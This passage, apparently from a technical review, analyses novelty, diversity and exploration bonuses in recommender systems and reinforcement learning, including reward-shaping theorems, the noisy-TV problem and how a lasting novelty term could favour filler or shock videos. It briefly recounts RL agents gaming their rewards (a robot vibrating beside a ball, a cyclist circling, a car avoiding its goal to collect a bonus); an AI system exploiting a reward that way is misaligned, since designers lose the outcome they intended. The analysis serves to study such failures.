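Chen and colleagues, who work at Google, also tried a more selective method. Their recommender learns from logged user histories and maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so that later responses count as well as the immediate one. They sorted items into 10,000 topics according to which items users tend to consume one after the other. If a user responds to an item from a topic that is new to her, training multiplies the reward R by a constant:

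training reward = c · R if the topic is new to the user, and R otherwise (c > 1)

They multiply instead of adding for two reasons. An item that gets no response has R = 0, so it receives no bonus however surprising it is. Among equally surprising items, the ones users like best gain the most. An added bonus would be the same whether the user loved the item or ignored it.

This keeps out worthless items but not necessarily poor ones. Suppose A and B come from topics a user already watches and C from a new one. With c = 4, the value Chen and colleagues used in their live test, C's expected reward rises to 4 × 0.20 = 0.80, ahead of A at 0.60 and B at 0.70, whereas the weighted sum with λ = 0.05 left B in first place. Under the multiplier, any video from a new topic beats A if more than 15% of viewers complete it.

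Whether a topic counts as new depends on how far back the system looks in the user's history. With a look-back window of one day, 36% of the logged recommendations qualified for the multiplier. With seven days the share was 19%, and with a year it was 12%. The live test used seven days, so a chess fan who has watched no chess for eight days counts as discovering it, and will count again after another break of that length. The system can therefore keep applying the multiplier to an interest already in its records, although it learns little from doing so.

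Chen and colleagues varied the window because people's sense of surprise drifts, and something they have not seen for a long time can feel fresh when it returns. That may well be true, but it is a reason to value novelty rather than to collect data. Their check for novelty also considers only items the user responded to. If a user has ignored cooking videos a hundred times, cooking still counts as a new topic, and a rare response to a cooking video still earns four times the normal reward.

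### What the two methods did offline

For the offline comparison, Chen and colleagues trained each version three times on nearly a billion user histories, holding out 1% for evaluation. The recommender chose from the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours. Accuracy is a precision score for the first 50 recommendations, and serendipity is the share of recommendations that are from a new topic and welcome. The novelty figures are negative because the calculation leaves out a constant, but a higher figure still means more novelty.

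| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Novelty | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 |
| Entropy, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | −9.61 | 0.038 |
| Entropy, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 |
| Entropy, α = 1.0 | 0.047 | 0.871 | −8.91 | 0.029 |
| Entropy, α = 10 | 0.033 | 0.909 | −8.65 | 0.021 |
| Multiplier, 7 days | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 |
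| Multiplier and history flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | −10.20 | 0.046 |

As the formula suggests, entropy regularization made recommendations more varied and more obscure as α rose. At α = 1.0, however, accuracy fell by a third, and serendipity fell by more than a fifth because fewer of the surprises were welcome. The multiplier raised diversity about as much as entropy regularization did at α = 0.5, with a smaller loss of accuracy and a 19% gain in serendipity, but left novelty almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that obscure items are not necessarily more serendipitous than popular ones.

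The history flag in the last row marks each past item that was both new to the user and welcome, so that the network can treat those items differently when it updates its representation of the user. With the flag, the network responded slightly more to these items and 11% less to all others. Without the multiplier, the flag barely changed serendipity.

### What they did live

The live tests ran on a commercial platform with billions of users. Entropy regularization produced no significant gain in the company's measure of overall enjoyment at α = 0.1, and slightly worse results at α = 0.5. The fourfold multiplier produced a significant gain in enjoyment over six weeks. Users in that group also came back on more days and engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the difference in topics grew over time. When Chen and colleagues defined surprise by creator instead of by topic,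 the same kind of multiplier had no effect on enjoyment.

They attribute the improvement in long-term experience to serendipity. Entropy at α = 0.5 matched the multiplier on diversity and exceeded it on novelty, but only the multiplier improved enjoyment, and it also had higher serendipity. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, which seems right given how few systems they compared. The multiplier also kept more accuracy than entropy did, so greater diversity with a tolerable loss of accuracy would explain the results about equally well.

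In a further two-week test, casual users (those active on one to four days in two weeks) became core users significantly more often when the recommender had the history flag. Both groups had the multiplier that rewards novelty, so the test measured the effect of keeping better track of discoveries, not the effect of rewarding novelty.

The multiplier also operated under favourable conditions. It changed only which candidates reached a separate ranker, which could still drop a weak video from a new topic before anyone saw it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the multiplier decided the final order. Both groups also received some randomly sampled candidates, so the gain came on top of ordinary exploration.

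Finally, Chen and colleagues judged success by the company's own enjoyment measure and by return visits. They don't say how the company calculates enjoyment, and users may return more often because they find it harder to stay away. The results are good evidence that a novelty term can increase engagement, but much weaker evidence about whether users, on reflection, would want one.

### A limit on the cost

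Policies trained with entropy regularization can perform badly when a system has no data on the new items. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) tried to train policies to choose items that the previous policy could never show. They turned about 20,000 documents with topic labels into a recommendation problem in which each label is an item, and trained two standard methods with an entropy term. The resulting policies earned only 56% to 84% of the previous policy's reward. It's unclear how much of the loss the entropy term caused, because every method was run with it and, in a related simulation with film ratings, Kiyohara and colleagues attributed such failures to overestimated rewards.

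Their remedy is to set a minimum reward. The system may increase entropy only if, with high confidence, its reward will be at least 95% of the previous policy's. In the two-place feed, that minimum is 95% of 1.3, or 1.235 completions, so C could replace A in at most about 16% of feeds, however large λ was. This constraint limits how much reward can be traded for entropy, but the system still has a lasting incentive to make that trade, and somebody has to choose the limit.

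At first, the floor kept the system from trying many new items. Kiyohara and colleagues then released the policy in several rounds and let each round use up the margin by which earlier rounds had exceeded the floor. When the starting policy was poor, the share of new items rose from 9.1% with one round to 10.8% with five, while the reward fell from 109% to 103% of the previous policy's. When the starting policy was already close to the best possible, the share of new items was still only 2.4% after five rounds.

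### Several rewards learned side by side

A system can also keep its rewards apart while it learns and combine them only when it has to choose. Stamenković, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*, call their version SMORL, for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning. It has three rewards:

- accuracy: 1 for an item that the user clicks next
- diversity: 1 minus the similarity between the top recommendation and the last item clicked
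- novelty: 1 if the top recommendation is outside the most popular 10% of items, and 0 otherwise

SMORL learns a separate estimate of the long-run value of each of its three rewards, then adds the estimates using weights that the operator has set. Learning the rewards separately makes the weights easier to change, but the operator must still decide how much of one reward to give up for another. The novelty reward is cruder than self-information but safer in one respect. An item just outside the most popular tenth earns as much as one that nobody has seen, so the system gains nothing extra by recommending the most obscure items.

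Stamenković and colleagues added these rewards to four existing models and tested them on logs from two online shops. On the second shop's data, one of the models, SASRec, included the user's next click in its top ten 30.9% of the time, and its top-ten lists covered 63.0% of the catalogue. Adding only the accuracy reward raised the hit rate to 33.0% but reduced coverage to 54.9%. With all three rewards, the hit rate was 35.2% and coverage was 66.7%. Stamenković and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because most users have more varied interests than recommenders usually serve. So a novelty term need not reduce accuracy, at least on logged clicks. But no user saw the new recommendations, and the tests measured novelty as coverage of less popular items, which is close to what the novelty term rewarded.

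Rewarding novelty alone made the model worse at finding relevant items, and rewarding diversity alone did the same to a lesser degree. Rewarding both together caused no such drop. The best overall strength for the added rewards ranged from 0.75 to 10 depending on the model and the shop, which suggests that designers can't copy the weighting from one system to another. Stamenković and colleagues say they aimed to show that operators can control the balance and did not try to find the ideal one.

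The system of Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Modeling User Novelty-Seeking Intent in Recommender Systems*, works on two levels, on the reasonable view that the same person may want something new on the morning train and a familiar series on Saturday night. The upper level sets a direction for a whole session, and the lower level picks each item within it. Their rewards are plain sums:

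session reward = average rating + average difference between the items shown

item reward = rating + distance from the last item consumed

These sums omit λ, which amounts to setting it to 1, so the scales Li and colleagues use for ratings and distances determine how the two trade off. Content also becomes novel again sooner here than in the system with a seven-day window. The item reward depends only on the current item and the one before it, so a user who alternates between chess and cooking gets something "novel" every time.

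In a simulation with 10,000 users and 10,000 items, removing the novelty term lowered the average reward from 0.508 to 0.500, and removing the diversity term lowered it to 0.497. This result is hard to interpret because each simulated user has a taste for novelty, positive or negative, that changes between sessions and directly affects their ratings. A system that predicted ratings perfectly would already offer novelty whenever a user wanted it, yet the extra term rewards novelty even for users who dislike it. The term may have helped by making the system try more varied items while it was learning, in which case it acted partly as an exploration bonus. Li and colleagues also tested the system on three real datasets, but they filled in the missing ratings with the simulation's rating formula, so those tests share the simulation's assumptions.

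### Two practices called exploration

The literature uses the word "exploration" for both learning and novelty. Su and colleagues use it to mean showing items the system is uncertain about. Chen and colleagues mean "exploration for discovering something new for the user", which they distinguish from the familiar aim of reducing model uncertainty. *Don't Waste It* (2025) defines exploration, without reference to uncertainty, as finding content that a user may like but has not yet engaged with. Mahajan and colleagues combine the two senses when they say they want to explore topics they are less certain about in order to find more interests, "or introduce new ones to users".

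One formula can include both exploration for learning and a lasting preference for novelty. The score in *Context Uncertainty in Contextual Bandits with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2022) adds three terms, for relevance, for difference from the user's history and for uncertainty about the item. The paper uses the word "exploration" for the second term, but only the third is a bonus for missing data, which the paper relates to the familiar 1/√n. This bonus shrinks as data accumulates, while the term for difference could be as large after a million showings as at the start.

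Kiyohara and colleagues distinguish "strategic exploration", in which a system gathers information about uncertain items, as upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling do, from "user exploration", in which it presents new and varied items to improve the user's experience. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, similarly distinguish the platform's uncertainty about a user from the user's own curiosity about an item. They add a curiosity term to the ordinary relevance score. The term is highest for items at a moderate distance from what the user knows, provided she already knows something related. It disappears once she has consumed the item, but not when the system has only learned how she would respond to it.

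These names describe what designers want from a method, and methods with the same goal can work very differently. Mahajan and colleagues used Thompson sampling to introduce users to new interests, and dropped a creator whom the user kept ignoring. Chen and colleagues' multiplier has the same purpose but no such stopping point.

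## When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has a formal test that separates the two kinds of bonus. A bonus passes if the policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. A bonus that fails can change what the system optimizes.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action, receives a reward R and moves to the next state s′. It tries to maximise the return,

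G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a recommender, the state might be what a user has watched so far, and the action the next video. When real rewards are rare, designers often add a second reward F to guide the system, a practice known as reward shaping.

Reward shaping can go wrong. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Another learner, rewarded for cycling towards a goal, rode in small circles and kept collecting the reward.

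In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of one particular form are safe. The designer chooses a potential φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as its closeness to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

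Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the task continues indefinitely and φ is bounded, the term γᵀφ(s_T) shrinks to zero. That leaves −φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because it is fixed before the first action. All returns therefore shift by the same amount, and their order does not change. For example, a cyclist who earns a bonus by approaching the goal loses it when turning away, so riding in circles gains nothing.

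*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that, for simple learners that keep a table of estimated values, shaping with a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates. The potential is like a first guess that experience can correct.

Most bonuses don't cancel out, so their total depends on what the policy does. In the weighted sum with λ = 0.05, replacing A with C adds a novelty bonus of 0.45 to every feed. Nothing later subtracts this bonus, so it outweighs the 0.4 completions that each feed loses.

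A bonus without the potential form can still leave the best policy unchanged. With λ = 0.04, A and B remain the best pair, but only because of the completion rates in this example. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Among bonuses that depend on the current state, the action and the next state, only the potential form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged whatever the task's rewards and the effects of its actions (apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the reward).

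### Knowledge as part of the state

This proof doesn't cover exploration, because its potential depends only on the state of the environment. A bonus for learning about video B also depends on what the system has observed, since it changes with how often the system has shown B. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) therefore expands the state to a pair (s, h), where s is the environment's state and h is the complete history of what the system has observed. This framework, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), goes back to around 1960. Within it, a learning algorithm is a policy, since it turns everything observed so far into the next action. The ideal Bayesian planner described earlier solves a small problem of this kind.

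Lidayan and colleagues split the value of such a state into two parts:

V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)]

Here V* is the best expected return and h₀ is the history before any learning. The first part is the value of opportunity, or what it's worth to be in state s with only the initial beliefs. The part in brackets is the value of information, or what the system has gained from learning.

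Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings a reward of 21 per step. A neighbouring bush brings 150 per step with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, and each move between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, whereas checking the bush and returning if it is bare is worth 600. A caterpillar that starts on the bush can expect 637, so the bush has the higher value of opportunity. If it finds food there, its prospects rise to 3,000, and the additional 2,363 is the value of information. (Finding the bush bare counts as a loss under this definition, but the average over both findings is positive.)

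Many common learning algorithms would never check the bush, because they compare plans as if they could not change them later. Moving to the bush permanently is worth only 280, so they would stay on the weed. An exploration bonus can compensate for this error by adding some of the value the algorithm leaves out.

The bonus that Lidayan and colleagues study has the same form as before, but its potential can depend on the whole history:

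F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Their first theorem concerns the choice between learning algorithms. If a bonus has this form, the best algorithm with the bonus is also the best without it, and no other form guarantees this in every problem. The potentials cancel as they did in the 1999 proof, so

expected return with the bonus = expected return without it − φ(h₀).

An algorithm that comes within some distance of the best possible return with the bonus comes equally close without it.

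Lidayan and colleagues tested this theorem on a program that learns how to learn. An agent had ten pulls across two slot-machine arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. An outer program adjusted the agent over many such games. At first the agent switched arms too often, so the researchers counted its pulls of whichever arm had paid out first. The program found the best strategy sooner when they used this count as a potential. But when they added the count directly to the reward, the agent stuck too closely to the first arm that paid out, even if it was the poor one, and never reached the best result.

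### Bonuses that run out

The first theorem compares algorithms over their whole lifetime. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm repeatedly chooses a policy for the next episode, which for a recommender might be one user session. If an episode starts at training step t and lasts N steps, part of the bonus remains:

return with the bonus = real return − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ)

The first potential is the same for every policy, but the last, reached N steps later, depends on the policy. A policy that tries more unfamiliar things can finish with a higher potential, so the bonus can get the system to explore by temporarily changing which policy comes out best.

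The second theorem gives conditions under which this influence fades. The potential must be bounded, and it must never decrease during training. Then for every ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, for all t > H,

E[G under π′ₜ] > E[G under π*] − ε.

Here G is the real return, π′ₜ is the policy that maximises the return with the bonus at step t, and π* is the best policy without it. After enough training, pursuing the bonus can reduce the system's real reward by only an arbitrarily small amount.

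A potential that never falls and has an upper bound must eventually level off. After that, the current policy gains almost nothing from raising it further. Any policy with a clearly higher real return would also have a higher total, because a potential that never falls cannot subtract from that return.

The second guarantee is weaker than the first because it is approximate and sets no limit on how long the bonus may take to lose its influence. The proof also requires episodes of equal length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add the bonuses from the missing steps at the end of that episode.

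An experiment with 100 levers shows the difference between a bonus that runs out and one that does not. Only one lever gave a reward, 10 points per pull. Lidayan and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm with γ = 0.9 and ran each version with 32 random seeds. The first version used the number of different levers tried so far as its potential. After k different levers have been tried, the bonus is 0.9k − k = −0.1k for a repeat and 0.9(k + 1) − k = 0.9 − 0.1k for a new lever, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. This is enough to attract an agent that hasn't found the reward, but much less than the 10 points from pulling the rewarded lever again. Even if the reward were smaller, the agent would run out of new levers. After all 100 have been tried, every pull carries the same bonus of −10, so the bonus cannot influence the choice.

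With this bonus, the agent tried more levers than an agent without one, and it still learned to pull the rewarded lever at every step.

The second version added ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls to the reward. (An appendix prints this bonus with a minus sign, but only a plus fits the reported behaviour.) This agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others. Pulling only the rewarded lever gives 10 points per pull and no entropy bonus. Using one pull in ten for another lever lowers the real reward to an average of 9 but adds a bonus of about 3.3, calculated with natural logarithms, for a total of 12.3. The agent can collect this bonus for as long as it keeps switching, although it has nothing left to learn. With a much smaller weight on entropy, pulling only the rewarded lever would have remained the best choice.

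Lidayan and colleagues found the same contrast in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must back up one slope to gather enough speed to reach a flag on the other. The car loses a point at each step until it gets there. When they rewarded the car's distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the flag and collect the bonus instead. Using the current distance as a potential neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back. When they used the greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed, as the potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner. This potential never falls, and the width of the track limits it. It is safe at any scale, whereas the harm from the plain distance bonus depends on the bonus's size.

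### Paying the bonus back

Designers can also keep an ordinary novelty bonus and cancel it at the end of each episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus as usual until the last step and then subtract everything the agent has collected, adjusted for discounting:

final bonus = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

The discounted bonuses in an episode therefore add up to zero for every policy. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later, which is true of most novelty and curiosity bonuses. The best policy then stays the same from the first episode, even if the original bonus never fades.

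Subtracting all the bonuses at once can teach an agent to regard whatever it sees near the end of an episode as bad, which works against exploration. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a second version, which first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the final correction averages zero.

They tested both on DoorKey, a small maze where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode. Because this count reset every episode, the bonus did not fade over training. The first setting used α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, and the second used α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995.

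| Version | First setting: training steps (millions) | First setting: steps per episode | Second setting: training steps (millions) | Second setting: steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | never converged | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Paid back at the end | 2.29 | 37.1 | never converged | 634.7 |
| Paid back, average removed | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |

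In the second setting, the adjusted version converged almost five times as fast as the ordinary bonus and reached the goal in fewer steps. The unadjusted version never converged, even though the same proof applies to it. These theorems establish which policy is best but not whether a learner will find it. The ordinary bonus was fastest in the first setting, perhaps because the agent with the adjusted version learned too early that the bonus was ultimately worthless.

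Forbes and colleagues later generalised the method so that designers can choose when during the episode to subtract the bonuses already given. Another of their methods doesn't require this subtraction. As Bahrpeyma describes it, the method uses the learner's value estimates to correct the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires a lot of exploration, this method kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than having no bonus.

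Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the accumulated bonus at the end of an episode if the potential is meant to measure the value of information, because what an agent has learned remains useful afterwards. This objection makes sense for a recommender, where data about B from one user's session can improve the next user's feed. It doesn't undermine the proof, but designers have to choose between two options. Cancelling the bonus keeps the best policy exactly unchanged in every episode, but the total bonus doesn't reflect lasting knowledge. A potential that rises with knowledge does reflect it, but the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged is then approximate and may take a long time to apply.

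### Fading without a proof

Most novelty bonuses have neither guarantee. Bahrpeyma sorts shaping methods into five classes by the strength of what researchers have proved about them, and puts bonuses for rarely visited or hard-to-predict states in the weakest class, where the support is mainly experimental. The review is a single-author preprint and does not claim to be systematic, but this judgement follows from the theorems. These bonuses usually shrink as particular states become familiar, but they can still keep rewarding the agent for finding new ones.

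Some researchers want bonuses that do not fade. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, criticises novelty and prediction-error bonuses because they vanish and "cannot provide sustainable exploration incentives". Yuan's alternative rewards the agent for spreading its visits widely across states. The criticism is reasonable for hard games where the usual bonus fades before the agent has found any real reward. But if the new bonus continues after the agent has learned the game, it has become a second objective.

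### Testing the bonuses in a feed

Lidayan and colleagues did not apply their theorems to recommenders, so the application here is an inference. Let the potential be the number of distinct topics the system has ever tried with a user. This number never falls, and with 761 topics, as in the system of Wang, Ma and colleagues, it cannot exceed 761, so it meets both conditions of the second theorem. With a weight of 0.05 completions per topic and no discounting, the first video from each topic earns the bonus and later ones earn nothing. The lifetime bonus from one user is therefore at most about 38 completions. Under the weighted sum, C's novelty earns 0.5 in every feed and passes that total after 77 feeds.

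The share of new items in today's feed fails the test. Used as an ordinary reward, it favors new items every day, however well the system knows the user. Using it as a potential doesn't satisfy the second theorem either, because the share can fall as well as rise. When the system plans one session at a time, a policy that ends the session with new items keeps its advantage over one that ends with familiar items, no matter how long the system has trained.

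How much extra reward Chen and colleagues' multiplier can add depends on how far back the system looks. With the seven-day window, a topic can become new repeatedly, so the total bonus has no limit. With an unlimited look-back, each topic could earn the extra reward only once. At c = 4, each of the 10,000 topics could then add three completions to the training reward, for a maximum of 30,000, which no user is likely to reach soon.

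The simple exploration bonus of 1/√n doesn't meet the conditions either. Its sum over the first n showings of a video is roughly 2√n, which is about 200 after 10,000 showings and grows without limit. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so failing them doesn't prove that a bonus does harm. The case for the simple bonus therefore still rests on the way it shrinks with every showing, at least in a fixed catalogue.

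### Growing catalogues and drifting tastes

Real catalogues are not fixed. If the potential counts distinct videos instead of topics, it has no upper limit on a platform where people keep uploading. If a video's first showing earns a bonus of more than the 0.4 completions lost by showing filler like C instead of A, the system can gain indefinitely by showing a new piece of filler in A's place every time. Lidayan and colleagues describe the same problem with a television that has infinitely many channels, all different and none useful.

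Designers can restore a ceiling by counting something that doesn't grow with the catalogue, such as topics. They could also use a potential that Lidayan and colleagues propose for curiosity bonuses, which is a prediction model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of cases. In a recommender, the model might predict responses for a fixed sample of users and videos. Its accuracy cannot exceed 100% however many videos arrive, and showing filler earns no bonus unless it improves the predictions. But the sample would become outdated, and each replacement would give the system another chance to earn the bonus.

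Drifting tastes cause a similar difficulty. Someone who ignored cooking videos two years ago may enjoy them now, but a count of topics ever tried doesn't reward the system for checking again. Designers could let old trials expire, but then the potential falls and the second theorem no longer applies. With 761 topics and a bonus of 0.05 completions each, trials that expire after a year allow about two topic bonuses a day for one user, worth 0.1 completions in total. Trials that expire after a week allow up to 109 a day, worth 5.4 completions.

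Neither figure is zero, so the distinction is a matter of degree on a platform that keeps changing. If tastes change within a year, the slower schedule mostly rewards gathering information that the system needs. The weekly schedule mostly rewards showing topics for which the system already has the user's response, if tastes change no faster than that.

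## How a lasting novelty term rewards filler and shock content

If novelty keeps earning a reward, the best policy shifts towards whatever content supplies it most easily. Filler does this well because a video that hardly anyone has seen scores high, whatever its viewers think of it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because maximising the score is enough to select worthless clips that people happened to upload. Creators add to the problem once they notice which videos get shown and make more of them. Shock content depends more on creators, since somebody has to make a video that startles people who have no interest in its subject.

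### The noisy television

The standard demonstration of the filler problem comes from reinforcement learning. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. At each step, a network predicted a condensed version of the next screen, and the agent's reward was the size of the error:

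curiosity reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

A corridor stops giving the agent reward once the network has learned what it looks like, so the agent moves on. With one way of condensing the screen, curious agents outscored agents acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, even though the points played no part in their training. Burda and colleagues suspect this is because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty and playing well often coincide. Uploads on a video platform aren't arranged in such a sequence.

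When the reward is prediction error, random events keep producing it. Suppose one pixel of a screen turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the network trains. The agent can collect this reward forever, although there is nothing left to learn. Burda and colleagues point out that the same problem arises without true randomness when a model is too weak to learn a pattern or its input shows too little of it.

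Burda and colleagues did not observe this in the games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal in a nine-room maze and got a reward only at the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, whereas agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably in sufficiently long runs.

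Researchers had known about the problem since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). One later remedy was to predict only the screen features that help a network infer the agent's last action. A television that flickers by itself gives no clue about the agent's actions, so these features mostly exclude it. The extra action in the maze defeated this remedy because a change of picture then showed what the agent had done.

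Whether a feed has the same weakness depends on what the system has to predict. If the bonus is the squared error in predicting whether a viewer completes a video, even a perfect model has an average error of p(1 − p) for a video with completion rate p. That is 0.24 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.16 for C, so this bonus would permanently favour videos that half the audience abandons, rather than filler. A bonus for surprising images or sounds would favour random clips, as in the maze.

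### An endless supply of new channels

Self-information, the novelty measure in the running example, is based on viewer counts, not prediction errors. A television with twenty channels would soon score low on it, because each channel becomes familiar. Filler is more like a television with infinitely many channels. Lidayan and colleagues note that such a television also defeats random network distillation, a method that researchers developed partly in response to the noisy television. The method estimates how familiar the current screen is instead of predicting the next one, so its novelty reward fades for a television that flips between a few pictures but not for one that always shows a new picture.

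A platform with open uploads resembles the second television. In the weighted sum with λ = 0.05, C keeps A out until one user in 512 has seen C, but then a new upload starts at the top of the scale. The formula gives a video with no viewers infinite novelty, so a real system has to cap it. If the system counts every video as having at least one viewer, a new upload on a platform with a billion users has 29.9 bits of novelty. That is worth about 1.5 completions, more than any video could score from completions alone.

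| Filler video | Outscores B until | Outscores A until |
|---|---|---|
| 20% complete it, like C | 1 in 8,192 users have seen it (about 122,000) | 1 in 512 users have seen it (about 1.95 million) |
| Nobody completes it | 1 in 131,072 users have seen it (about 7,600) | 1 in 8,192 users have seen it (about 122,000) |

Suppose each of the billion users opens one feed a day. If B keeps its place, 512 new videos like C are enough to keep A out of every feed that day. With 16,384 of them, filler can take both places in every feed, and completions per feed drop from 1.3 to 0.4. Under the simple exploration bonus of 1/√n, every new video would also get a trial, but of only six showings, so 16,384 uploads would take up about 98,000 of the two billion showings.

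Fresh uploads also make λ harder to choose. At λ = 0.04, A still outranks C, which one user in 1,024 has already seen, but a new upload of the same quality scores about 1.4 and displaces both A and B. To keep such uploads out entirely, λ must be below about 0.014. At that level, B's two extra bits over A are worth less than 0.03 completions, so the term would do little to promote the moderately unfamiliar videos that designers presumably meant it to help.

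These results come from a model with invented completion rates and no other safeguards. They follow from the formula, but they don't show how often filler would win on a real platform, where a ranker, spam rules and many other signals also affect the outcome.

### Mass-produced video in real feeds

Generative AI has made the supply side of this model more realistic. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* estimates that 21% to 33% of what YouTube shows may be "AI slop" or "brainrot". According to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, Kapwing defines slop as carelessly produced content made with automated tools to collect views and subscribers or to influence political opinions. Brainrot means pointless, repetitive clips that hold attention through fast cuts, bright colours and absurdity. Kapwing sells AI-powered video tools, so it has an interest in the subject,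 but no obvious reason to exaggerate the amount of slop.

The estimate comes from a single new account. Of the first 500 YouTube Shorts in its feed, 104 were AI-generated and 165 counted as brainrot (Thubron, *More than 20% of YouTube's feed is now "AI slop," report finds*). Kapwing later repeated the exercise on TikTok, where 59% of the videos shown to a new account were slop, about three times the rate on YouTube (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*). *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) gives the study's size as 10,742 TikTok videos, but the 59% refers only to the new account's feed. The rest of the study compared 20 categories. Slop was most common in children's content such as cartoons, followed by science and education, health, and history (Monitor, *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*).

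These figures show that filler is plentiful and that it reaches users. They don't link it to a novelty or freshness term, because Kapwing recorded what appeared in the feeds and couldn't see how the platforms scored it. A new account is also a poor test of novelty weighting. It has no history, so every topic counts as new, and the platform has to rely on general popularity or exploration.

Some of the evidence suggests that novelty isn't the cause. Geo News' *Key to going viral on YouTube isn't creativity, it's brainrot AI slop* reports that Kapwing also examined 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels and found 278 that consisted entirely of slop, with 63 billion views in total. The most viewed, an Indian channel, has over two billion views. Self-information would give low novelty scores to videos that have already reached such large audiences. Cheap production and a ranking based on engagement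 could explain their success without any reward for novelty, and the analysts Geo News cites credit absurdity, simple plots and algorithmic amplification.

None of this evidence shows that a novelty term caused an incident on a platform. A platform could test for this problem by running the same recommender with and without the term and comparing how much filler and shock content each version shows.

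### Why shock content passes the multiplier

Pure noise gets no reward under the fourfold multiplier that Chen and colleagues used. But a video from a new topic needs only a quarter of a familiar video's engagement to match its reward, so a completion rate of 15% would match A and 17.5% would match B. Two videos from new topics, each with an 18% completion rate, would together get a training reward of 1.44, compared with 1.3 for A and B. Actual completions would fall from 1.3 to 0.36 per feed.

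The multiplier also applies to later rewards. If the user responds to a recommendation, its training reward includes the discounted rewards from everything the user does afterward, and Chen and colleagues multiply the whole sum. Suppose one user finishes a familiar video and then engages with others, for a total reward of 10, while another finishes a disturbing video from a new topic and soon leaves the app, for a total of 3. The fourfold multiplier raises the 3 to 12, so training favours the disturbing video even though it led to far less engagement. Counting later rewards would normally penalise a video that drives people away, but here the multiplier can outweigh that penalty.

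A recommendation earns the extra reward when its topic is new to the user and the user responds. A good recommendation usually meets both conditions only if the system has correctly guessed an interest the user has never shown. That is difficult, which is why serendipity is valuable. A video of a violent accident or a bizarre medical claim can meet both conditions without such a guess. It is likely to fall outside most users' recent topics, and many people will stop to look whatever their interests are, so it can reach a 15% completion rate without being matched to viewers. Creators can therefore make such videos while knowing very little about their audience.

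The way the system defines topics limits how much it rewards shock content. Chen and colleagues' topics reflect what people watch in succession, so accident videos that some users habitually watch one after another would tend to end up in the same topic, and a user would count as discovering that topic only once per seven-day window. Creators could avoid this limit by spreading shock across many subjects, such as a frightening claim about food one day and an animal attack the next.

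The arithmetic follows from the multiplier's formula, but the idea that shocking videos would benefit from the multiplier is an inference. Measured enjoyment rose in Chen and colleagues' live test, although the separate ranker may have removed unpleasant candidates.

### Surprise and the spread of false news

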